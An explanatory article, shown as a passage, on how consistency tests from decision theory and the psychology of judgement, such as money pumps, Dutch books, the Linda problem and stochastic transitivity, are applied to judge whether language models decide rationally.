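# How consistency tests from the psychology of judgement are used to assess whether AI decisions are rational

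## What a consistency test is and why it is applied to AI

In a consistency test, a tester asks a person or a machine several related questions and checks whether the answers, taken together, break a stated rule. Psychologists and economists have used such tests since at least the 1950s to study whether human choices and probability judgements are rational. In the early 2020s, researchers began using them on AI systems too, mainly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

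### Three hotels and one cent

Suppose a language model books hotels for a traveller. Offered two hotels at a time, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. It is allowed to spend a cent of the traveller's money each time it switches to a hotel it prefers. The traveller starts with a room at A. An agency offers to swap A for C for one cent, and the model accepts because it prefers C to A. It then pays a cent to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. The traveller is back in hotel A with three cents less, and the agency can repeat the cycle, which would cost the traveller $30 over a thousand rounds.

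In this field, the model "prefers" A to B if it picks A when it could have either, whether or not it has wants or feelings. A utility function gives every option a score, so that the preferred option of any two has the higher score. No such scores exist for the three hotels, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A, which would put A's score above itself. In decision theory, an axiom is a rule that rational choices or beliefs are supposed to obey. The model has broken the axiom of transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well.

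A series of trades like the agency's is called a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the first example to a 1955 paper and the name to a 1965 paper. In his retelling, a dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate chooses by rank when two salaries are close and by money when they are far apart. He therefore prefers the full professorship to the associate, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full. The dean charges him $20 for each exchange, and after three exchanges the candidate is $60 poorer and holds the contract he started with. Each preference is sensible enough on its own, so the fault appears only when all three are compared.

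Philosophers dispute whether a real agent would ever lose money this way, since an agent that foresaw the whole series of trades could refuse the first one. The test does not require trades, however. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between two options at a time, repeated options across questions, and checked every set of three options for circular preferences. A model's score was the share of these sets without circular preferences.

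### Dutch books and representation theorems

A Dutch book, the equivalent of a money pump for beliefs, is a set of bets that someone accepts at their own stated probabilities and that loses them money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the standard example, in which someone believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its denial to degree 0.51. If a degree of belief is a fair price for a bet, this person will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. If a bookmaker sells them both tickets, they spend $1.02 and receive $1, because exactly one ticket pays. Had both numbers been 0.49, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from them for 98 cents instead. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey. According to the encyclopedia, he mentioned it only in passing, and scholars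 disagree about what he meant it to prove.

A representation theorem is a proof that behaviour obeys certain axioms if and only if some utility function, some set of probabilities, or both together could account for it. A small one applies to the hotel example. For a finite list of options, scores that fit every choice exist if and only if the choices contain no circle. As argued above, a circle would put an option's score above itself. If there is no circle, at least one option loses to no other, and scores can be assigned by giving that option the highest score, removing it from the list and repeating with the rest. Whenever the model prefers X to Y, X is removed before Y and so gets the higher score. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved the counterpart for beliefs, which is that stated probabilities avoid every Dutch book if and only if they fit into one proper probability distribution.

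Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, because such a theorem is an "if and only if" statement, a model whose answers satisfy all its axioms has passed every test of that kind of rationality that those answers permit. The theorem allows any utility function, so a model that always booked the dirtiest hotel in town would pass.

### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond named the two standards coherence and correspondence. He defined coherence as "the consistency of the elements of the person's judgment" and correspondence as the match between a judgement and the fact it is about (quoted in Polonioli, 2015, *The uses and abuses of the coherence – correspondence distinction*).

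A person's probabilities can be coherent without being accurate, or close to accurate without being coherent. Suppose someone believes that a fair coin has a 90 per cent chance of landing heads and a 10 per cent chance of landing tails. The two probabilities add up to 100 per cent, so no bookmaker can build a Dutch book against them, but each is 40 points from the truth. Suppose also that it rains on 70 of every 100 days like tomorrow, and a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent and the chance of a dry day at 32 per cent. The first number is exactly right and the second is only two points off, but because they add up to 102 per cent, the forecaster is open to a sure loss of two cents in the dollar. Perfectly accurate probabilities would also be coherent, since true probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, but forecasters are seldom perfectly accurate.

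Hammond introduced the distinction between coherence and correspondence to make sense of a divided field. Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others in the "heuristics and biases" tradition judged people mostly by coherence. They counted it as an error, for example, when someone ranked "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Egon Brunswik had worked on correspondence, studying how accurately people judge the world around them. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who study quick rules of thumb, also emphasised correspondence and defended these rules by arguing that a heuristic need not be coherent. Polonioli reports that some rules of thumb that violate transitivity have proved more accurate than methods that satisfy it, though this research has its critics.

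The meanings of both terms have since shifted. Many psychologists now take coherence to mean agreement with a formal model, such as the laws of probability, and some have widened correspondence to cover speed, low effort or survival as well as accuracy. Polonioli would rather replace the terms with rule-based and goal-based rationality, but both remain in general use. In its wider sense, correspondence includes the success of decisions as well as the truth of beliefs. This is useful for assessing preferences, which cannot be true or false. A person's preference for tea over coffee, for example, can be assessed by whether it fits their other preferences, or by whether acting on it gets them what they want.

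### What "rational" means in four fields

This research is hard to read partly because "rational" means different things in different disciplines. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) compares how four disciplines use the word, roughly as follows.

| Field | What is rational | What is irrational |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Disputed: obeying logic and probability, or making good use of limited time, knowledge and attention | Biases and rules of thumb, though some psychologists disagree |
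| Economics | Having consistent preferences and maximising utility | Inconsistent preferences, or an action that gives up expected utility |
| Philosophy | Having justified beliefs and acting for good reasons | Unjustified or inconsistent beliefs and actions |
| AI | Acting so as to get the best expected outcome | An action that gives up expected utility |

An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, an option with an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. Economists have used the idea both to describe how people decide and to advise them on how they should, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Consistency tests depend on the second use, because a person who breaks an axiom of expected utility theory disproves the description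 but only fails to follow the advice.

Even as advice, the theory is limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents it as a minimal account of rationality, which covers how a person's beliefs and desires fit together but not whether the desires are decent or the beliefs reasonable. A consistency test therefore comes close to measuring what an economist means by "rational", but it captures much less of what an AI engineer means, which is that the system gets good results.

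### How a language model produces an answer

Given a text called the prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, but at any higher setting the same prompt can produce different answers. As Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, companies often run their models at a hidden temperature that users cannot change, so a tester has to measure the randomness instead of switching it off.

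Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which makes it an instruct model, the kind most people have used. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and in many current systems the user can turn this on or off.

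Test results can depend a good deal on whether a model reasons before it answers. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran models of several sizes with reasoning on and off, and their results suggest that reasoning affects the coherence of a model's preferences more than size does. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked models for the highest tax that a household should pay for cleaner rivers. Two models gave answers 2.8 and 2.3 times as high when they were allowed to reason first as when they had to give only a dollar figure. The procedure a tester uses to get a choice or a number from a model is called elicitation, and a finding about a model's preferences always depends on the elicitation used.

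Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi see a mismatch between training language models to predict the next token and judging their output as people judge human speech, for its truth and coherence. Next-token training doesn't directly reward agreement between answers to two separate prompts. Any consistency in a base model must have come from the training text or developed as a by-product of learning to predict it.

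### Contradiction, variation and error

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses a football forecast to illustrate a contradiction between answers. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It must then give them at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win the cup without doing so. If it gives them only 40 per cent, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. A tester can see this without knowing the result of the tournament, but can't tell from the two numbers which forecast is wrong.

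Variation is the difference between a model's answers when a tester asks the same question twice. The model might give Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the cup and then a 46 per cent chance, only because the software drew different tokens. Error is a mismatch between the model's answers and the facts, so measuring it requires results. One tournament would provide little evidence, since a forecast of 50 per cent is compatible with either outcome. A tester would have to collect many such forecasts and check whether about half of the events happened.

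Random variation in a model's answers can look like inconsistency. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models change their estimate of a risk when the stakes are mentioned, which should make no difference to the risk. They asked each model for a probability five times from the evidence alone and took the average, then asked once more with the stakes included. A single answer will nearly always differ somewhat from an average of five, even if the stakes have no effect, so they calculated how large a gap chance alone would produce. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average gap is about 4.4 points by their formula. Only a gap larger than this is evidence that the stakes changed the estimate.

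A model can also look sound because its answers are so steady. In the river study, Alexander and Kling had six models advise a household how to vote on a clean-water policy, at annual taxes from $20 to $3,000, and asked every question ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, voted yes in all 600 trials of the first round, whatever the tax. Yet when the researchers asked it for the highest tax worth paying, its typical answers lay between $575 and $1,650, even for a household with a higher income. Random variation cannot explain this gap, but a habit of saying yes might. The researchers had not yet checked for such a habit by swapping the order of the two answers.

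How consistency relates to error is an empirical question, and it takes an answer key to study it. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put financial questions with known answers to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then altered each question in ways such as reordering the options, paraphrasing it or translating it. They counted a model as consistent on an item if its answers agreed almost entirely across the versions. Their 23,170 observations divide like this:

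| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 |

Inconsistency was a warning sign, since about a third of the inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 6 per cent of the consistent ones. But checking only for inconsistency would have missed 60 per cent of the wrong answers, because the models were consistent on nearly everything.

### Why the tests suit AI

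When a tester has an answer key, marking the answers against it is usually better than testing for consistency. But many of the decisions that people now bring to AI systems have no answer key. Alexander and Kling mention judging whether a ballot measure is worth its cost and deciding how to weigh competing values. Fluri and colleagues add bail decisions, where a court that jails a suspect never learns whether he would have reoffended.

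They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human who could mark its judgements. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Turning or mirroring a board without pawns or castling does not change the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of cases, or about 1,200 boards. The researchers ran the program in a mode without randomness, so random variation was not the cause. In each of these cases the program had misjudged at least one of two equivalent positions, which even a beginner could see by comparing the ratings.

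Consistency tests are also cheaper to run on a language model than on people. The number of comparisons grows fast with the number of options, so that fifty options make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. A human volunteer would be exhausted long before the end, but Andrews observes that this growth may be an advantage with a language model, since a tester can generate artificial questions and collect many answers cheaply. Yamin and colleagues combined 200 cases with five sets of costs and eight ways of describing the decision, and asked each question twice, which made 16,000 prompts for each way of prompting. Each prompt can also open a new conversation, so a model without access to earlier conversations cannot copy its previous answers, whereas a volunteer may remember an answer and repeat it to look consistent.

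The axioms also arguably apply more strictly to an AI adviser than to a person. Alexander and Kling observe that someone who would pay less for a larger benefit may only be showing the limits of human attention. An adviser that tells a household to pay less for a policy that delivers strictly more has made a mistake that harms the household.

Applying these tests to language models raises new difficulties. A human volunteer is the same person throughout a session, but a model can play a cautious forecaster in one prompt and a reckless gambler in the next, and it is unclear why their probabilities should agree. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency within that batch. A second difficulty is that models learn from text that includes the research literature, so a model may recognise a published test and produce the expected answer. Alexander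 and Kling left out the published name of their water-quality scale for this reason, but they concede that this reduces the risk without removing it.

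## Classic reasoning problems given to language models

The simplest way to test a language model's rationality is to borrow a problem that psychologists wrote for people. A tester picks a problem that many people get wrong in the same way, gives it to the model, and classes each answer as correct, wrong in the way people usually are, or wrong in another way. Separating the two kinds of wrong answer helps show whether the model has a human bias or can't do the problem.

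In one classic problem, a larger hospital delivers about 45 babies a day and a smaller one about 15. For a year, each records the days on which more than 60 per cent of the babies are boys, and the respondent must say which hospital records more such days. The correct answer is the smaller one, because the share of boys varies more when there are fewer births. Chance alone produces about 55 such days a year there and about 25 at the larger hospital. People tend to answer that the numbers are about the same. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put the question 100 times to Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. It answered correctly 88 times and never gave the usual human answer. In the other 12 runs it must have picked the larger hospital, the only remaining option.

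### The Linda problem

The best-known problem of this kind comes from Tversky and Kahneman. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement?

Most people choose the second statement, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Suppose that 1,000 women fit the description and that 20 of them are bank tellers. Even if 19 of the 20 are feminists, the chance that Linda is a bank teller is 2 per cent, and the chance that she is both is 1.9 per cent. In general,

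P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and since the last factor is at most 1, the product can never exceed P(A). Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. The added detail makes the story fit Linda better, and people seem to judge by the fit.

Critics of the problem argue that some people may read "bank teller", when it appears next to the longer statement, as "bank teller who is not a feminist". The popular answer breaks no rule of probability on that reading. The same doubt could apply to a language model, because it learned from text written by people who talk this way.

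The problem also has only two possible answers, so any wrong answer matches the typical human error, and a model that guessed would be right half the time. Repeating the question helps show whether a model is guessing. Bini and colleagues gave the problem to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B 100 times each, and all four models answered correctly every time.

### Neglecting the base rate

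A base rate is how common something is in a group. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) uses a problem about an HIV test in which the base rate is one person in 10,000. The test always detects the virus, and it gives a false positive for one in 10,000 people without it. A friend tests positive, and the model has to say how likely it is that the friend has the virus.

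With such an accurate test, an answer close to 100 per cent is tempting. But if 10,000 people take the test, the one person with the virus tests positive, and so does about one of the other 9,999. Only one of the two positive results is genuine, so the answer is about 50 per cent. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(virus given positive) = (0.0001 × 1) / (0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.50

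Someone who answers "nearly 100 per cent" has left out the fact that the virus is as rare as a false positive, an error called base-rate neglect.

Some base-rate problems give a description instead of a test result. In one by Kahneman and Tversky, which Bini and colleagues reused, Jack is a careful, conservative father of four who enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. In one version, his description is drawn at random from descriptions of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and in the other from those of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Neither version has a single correct answer, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the description points to engineering. But however strongly it does, the odds that Jack is an engineer must be 49/9, or about 5.4, times as high in the first version as in the second. If the description is twice as typical of engineers as of lawyers, for example, the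 probability that he is an engineer is 82 per cent in the first version and 46 per cent in the second. A person who answers 60 per cent both times has ignored the base rate.

GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave rational answers to this problem in all 100 runs. Claude 3 Opus never did, but only 10 of its answers showed the mistake people typically make.

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more lopsided version. A researcher draws John at random from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. John is 34, expresses himself well, follows politics and has a nice house in a fancy neighbourhood. The expected answer is that he is more likely to be a nurse. This too depends on how strongly the description indicates a doctor, but the odds start at 199 to 1 in favour of a nurse. Even if half of all doctors and only a tenth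 of nurses were men, John's sex would lower those odds only to about 40 to 1.

### Early studies, 2022 to 2024

The early studies tested models that are now obsolete. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) treated GPT-3, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, as a participant in psychology experiments. Some of the problems were short stories like Linda's. GPT-3 solved difficult ones, but its answers depended heavily on how the story was presented, and it failed a causal reasoning task altogether. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi think small changes in wording caused GPT-3 to make errors because the original versions were in its training data.

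Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave models questions with an attractive wrong answer, and later extended the paper to GPT-4. Some questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test. One well-known item describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and asks when it covers half the lake. Many people say day 24, but the answer is day 47, because the patch doubles on the last day. Other questions were semantic illusions, which contain a false detail that readers tend to miss. A familiar example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. GPT-3 made errors like those of people, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, describe the later models as "hyperrational".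 From the smallest models to GPT-4, most answers went from oddly wrong to wrong in the way people's answers are, and then to correct.

In 2023, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi compared seven models by giving each one twelve tasks, ten times per task, for a total of 120 answers per model. Unlike most researchers, they also checked the reasoning behind correct answers.

| Model | Correct, sound reasoning | Correct, faulty reasoning | Wrong in the human way | Wrong in another way | No answer |
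|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83 | 14 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 66 | 12 | 15 | 26 | 1 |
| Bard | 43 | 28 | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 5 | 26 | 53 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 18 | 6 | 0 | 46 | 50 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6 | 23 | 4 | 84 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 23 | 20 | 73 | 1 |

Only about a fifth of the wrong answers matched the mistakes people typically make on these problems. The rest contained arithmetic errors, false statements or faulty logic, and sometimes a model worked out the right answer but then stated a different one.

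The choice of tasks may explain much of the apparent conflict with the earlier finding that GPT-3 erred as people do. Several of the twelve tasks required calculation, and every model did worse on those than on the others. An arithmetic mistake usually produces a number that no human bias would. "Human-like" also needs a careful definition. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi apply the term to correct answers with sound reasoning as well as to typical human mistakes. By that definition, GPT-4 was the most human-like of the seven models, mainly because it was right so often.

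### Near-rational beliefs and human-like preferences

By 2025, the strongest models solved many of the classic problems without error. Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models, plus a few reasoning models for comparison, on a benchmark they assembled from psychology, economics, game theory and related fields. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and four models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba all scored 1.00 out of 1, compared with the 0.21 they reported for humans.

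These models still differed on another test, Wason's selection task. The test-taker sees four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, and a rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over E and 7, because only an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 could break it. People often choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. On abstract tasks like this one, people scored 0.19, GPT-4o 0.33 and o1 1.00. When the rule concerned beer and the drinking age, people scored 0.44 and all six models scored perfectly.

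On a test of the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events, o1 did worse than people, scoring 0 against their 0.59. Reasoning did not always help, as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a slightly lower average on the cognitive tests than the company's V3 model.

Bini and colleagues found a clearer pattern by separating questions about beliefs from questions about preferences. Ten of their sixteen questions were about beliefs, such as Linda's job or a fair coin's next toss. The other six were about preferences, such as whether to accept a bet or wait a day for more money. For each kind of answer, the table counts the questions on which most of a model's 100 answers were of that kind.

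| Model | Belief questions, mostly rational (of 10) | Preference questions, mostly rational (of 6) | Preference questions, mostly human-like (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 2 | 3 |

One preference question, devised by Daniel Ellsberg, offers a choice of two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. You win $20 if you draw red. Most people choose the first urn, and they choose it again when the prize is for drawing black. Choosing it for red makes sense if fewer than half the balls in the second urn are red, and choosing it for black makes sense if fewer than half are black, but both cannot be true. All four models chose the first urn both times in every run.

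Newer and larger models were more rational about beliefs and less rational about preferences. A newer model was about 41 percentage points more likely than an older one to answer a belief question rationally, and about 23 points less likely to answer a preference question rationally. The researchers suspect that more data and computing power help models find the right answer to belief questions. They suspect that preferences become less rational because of training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they like. An earlier study by Itay Itzhak and colleagues, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite, gives this some support because it found that such training can introduce or strengthen biases.

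The evidence for this pattern is narrow, though. There are only six preference questions, GPT-4 split evenly on them, and all twelve models in the full study date from 2022 to 2024. The standard for a "rational" preference is also stricter than consistency. Two questions offer the same choice between a safe sum and a gamble once the money already in hand is included. Taking the gamble both times is consistent, but only taking the safe sum both times is scored as rational.

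### Famous problems in the training text

The Linda problem and its solution appear in many papers, textbooks and websites, so a model may reproduce the answer without being able to apply the conjunction rule to a new case. Researchers call this training-data contamination.

In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study, some models recognised the problems they were given. Google's Bard named the Linda problem in all ten runs, and GPT-4 named the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game-show contestant who may switch doors, in nine out of ten. But a model can have learned a solution without naming the problem, so the lack of a name is only weak evidence that the problem was new to the model.

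The same study also included easier versions of three tasks, one of which turned Wason's cards into letters that might lack the right stamp. People do better on these versions, but the models generally did not, though all those outside the Llama 2 family did improve on the HIV test. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the models did relatively well on the classic versions because they had seen those versions before.

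The usual remedy is to alter the problem. Zhou and colleagues changed names and numbers in the Cognitive Reflection Test, a base-rate test and a conjunction test. John the nurse became "Mr. WERITO", and the lily pads covered the lake in 24 days instead of 48. Of eight models, three kept the same score, including GPT-4o at 0.882, four did slightly worse and one improved. All the scores are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that the test had 17 questions and that the four models that did worse each answered one fewer question correctly.

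This is good evidence that the models were not just repeating memorised answers, but weaker evidence that they could reason, because the altered problems are solved the same way as the originals. A model that has learned "half the lake means one day earlier" will get the lily pad problem right for any number of days. A harder test would change the problem's structure so that the famous answer becomes wrong. For example, if the patch grew by the same area every day and covered the lake on day 48, it would cover half the lake on day 24, which is a wrong answer to the original problem.

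Freshly generated material avoids the difficulty. Bini and colleagues adapted a forecasting experiment in which each number in a series depends partly on the one before:

next value = ρ × current value + random shock

ρ (rho) measures how much of a high or low value carries over to the next one, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). People forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, especially when it is low. The researchers generated 600 series by computer, showed each model a chart of the first 40 values, and calculated the ρ implied by its forecasts. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true ρ when forecasting one step ahead, while three smaller models overestimated it as people do. The large models also overestimated ρ when they forecast five steps ahead, and when they forecast one step ahead after being told how the series worked. The results therefore support the claim that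 large models have near-rational beliefs on new material, but only for the easiest version of the task.

Contamination doesn't always help a model. In another experiment, Bini and colleagues told all twelve models to act as rational investors. They then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on risky choice and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. On three questions from that research, the share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload. Describing what people usually choose may also make a model more likely to choose it.

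### Comparing one model with many people

Bini and colleagues count each of their 100 calls to a model as one participant. But the answers all come from the same model, whereas people differ in knowledge, attention and temperament. At a temperature of zero, the 100 answers would be practically identical, so they would be no more informative than one.

Even at a temperature of 0.5, the four large models often gave uniform answers to the sixteen questions. In 52 of the 64 combinations of model and question, all 100 answers fell into the same group. A human sample would rarely be so uniform. The study's statistical tests can therefore show how a model responds to one exact prompt, but not whether it would respond the same way to a reworded one.

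Giving a model different characters to play doesn't necessarily make its answers vary as much as people's do. Zhou and colleagues assigned models a range of personal profiles and asked them five general-knowledge questions. Most of the models answered correctly whatever the profile, while people's answers varied widely.

Comparisons with human results also have weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues took their human scores from earlier publications, so the people and the models did not take the tests under the same conditions. Kahneman and Tversky gave the two versions of the Jack problem to different groups, but Bini and colleagues put both in one prompt. A model could see that only the numbers of engineers and lawyers had changed, which is a strong hint that those numbers matter.

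Refusals also complicate these tests. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study, Llama 2 70B gave no answer in 50 of its 120 runs, apparently because of its safety training, so those runs don't measure its grasp of probability. For such reasons, some researchers argue that humans and machines need different tests. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi reply that if a language model's purpose is to produce human-like language, human tests are a fair way to assess it.

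### Questionnaires about decision style

Some tests in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark require the model to rate its agreement with statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings" rather than solve a problem. A person can answer by recalling past behaviour, even if memory is unreliable, but a model at the start of a new conversation has no past behaviour to recall, so its rating shows only how it describes itself.

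On a self-report questionnaire about decision style, every model scored higher than people for rationality. Most models, especially the newer ones, also gave answers that described them as avoidant (putting decisions off), dependent (leaning on others) and spontaneous (deciding on the spur of the moment). These traits are hard to reconcile in one decision-maker. A tendency to agree with whatever the questionnaire suggests would explain the pattern, but the researchers did not test for one.

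The benchmark's average for cognitive science mixes self-ratings with scores on problems, so a model can raise its average by rating itself highly. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B gave itself a perfect 1.00 for rational thinking but scored 0.33 on the abstract version of Wason's task. DeepSeek's R1 rated itself at 0.74 and got all of those problems right.

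## Testing whether preferences run in a circle

A set of preferences either obeys transitivity or breaks it. But language models, like people, don't always answer the same question the same way. If a model picks gamble A over gamble B in 14 runs out of 20 and B in the other 6, it isn't obvious which it prefers. So a tester first has to restate transitivity as a rule about probabilities.

Testers who skip this step can mistake random variation for circular preferences. Suppose a language model picks at random, and a tester asks it once about each pair among three options. The three answers can combine in eight ways, two of which form a circle. The language model will therefore seem to have circular preferences a quarter of the time, although it has no preferences. Tak and colleagues scored language models by the share of triples without a circle, and random answers would score about 75 per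 cent on a measure like this.

The number of circles is also a poor guide to how inconsistent someone is. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a person who ranks 102 items but chooses the lower-ranked item in one pair. If the two items are two places apart in the ranking, this choice creates one circular triple. If they are the best and worst items, it creates 100, because each of the other items forms a circle with them.

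Circular preferences can expose someone to a money pump, and they can also make rankings unreliable. Developers often rank language models by having another model compare their answers with those of a fixed baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that such judges had non-transitive preferences, so the ranking changed with the choice of baseline.

### Weak stochastic transitivity

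Let P(AB) be the probability of choosing A when A and B are on offer. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, counted a person as preferring A to B if they chose A more than half the time. Applied to three options, this gives a rule called weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(AB) ≥ ½ and P(BC) ≥ ½, then P(AC) ≥ ½

The rule must hold for every three options, whichever of them the tester labels A, B and C. To check it, the tester finds which option the person chose more often in each pair, then looks for circles in these majority preferences. If the rule holds, the tester can give every option a score so that A scores at least as high as B exactly when P(AB) is at least ½.

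Weak stochastic transitivity is a suitable test for a decision-maker who has one fixed ranking and sometimes makes mistakes. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* notes that someone who maximises a utility plus random noise can never violate it if the noise is symmetrical. If the noise is asymmetrical, even a person with a fixed ranking might violate it.

The rule is called "weak" because there are stricter ones. Strong stochastic transitivity, as *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines it, requires P(AC) to be at least as large as the larger of P(AB) and P(BC). If someone picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, the strong rule requires them to pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, while the weak rule requires only 50 per cent.

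### The mixture model

Some people vary their choices for good reasons. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student, Jim, who lets his adviser choose where on campus they meet. She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days they meet. She ranks the alumni centre (A), the library (B) and the coffee shop (C) in the order ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Two thirds of the time, therefore, she picks A over B, and she picks B over C and C over A just as often. Jim concludes that her preferences are circular, but the circle appears only when he adds up her choices across days. None of her daily rankings contains one.

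The mixture model of transitive preference allows for people like her. ("Model" here means a statistical description of choices, not a language model.) It assumes that a decision-maker has a complete ranking in mind at every choice but may have a different one next time. P(AB) is then the total probability of all the rankings that place A above B. This leads to a second rule:

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

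To see why, suppose someone picks A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time. At most 10 per cent of their rankings fail to place A above B, and at most 10 per cent fail to place B above C. At least 80 per cent of the rankings therefore place A above B and B above C, and so A above C. This means P(AC) must be at least 0.8, which matches the formula. With up to five options, choices fit the mixture model if and only if the inequality holds for every set of three options. Larger sets need further conditions.

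A decision-maker can satisfy either rule while breaking the other:

| Choices | P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually in line with the order ABC | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Holds, as all three are at least ½ | Fails, as 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Equal mixture of ABC, BCA and CAB | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅓ | Fails, as ⅓ is below ½ | Holds, as ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1 |

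A failure of weak stochastic transitivity therefore doesn't prove that anyone had a circular preference at any moment. The adviser's choices are an instance of Condorcet's paradox, in which three voters with sensible rankings produce a circular majority. Passing weak stochastic transitivity also shows little about how firm the preferences are, because a 0.500001 probability of choosing one option over another counts the same as a probability of 1.

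### Tversky's gambles

Tversky designed a set of gambles to provoke circular choices:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He showed each prize as a number but each chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring chances looked almost alike. He expected some people to ignore the small difference between neighbouring chances and take the larger prize, which would lead them from e up to a. But the difference in chance between a and e is large enough to notice, so they would choose e over a and complete the circle.

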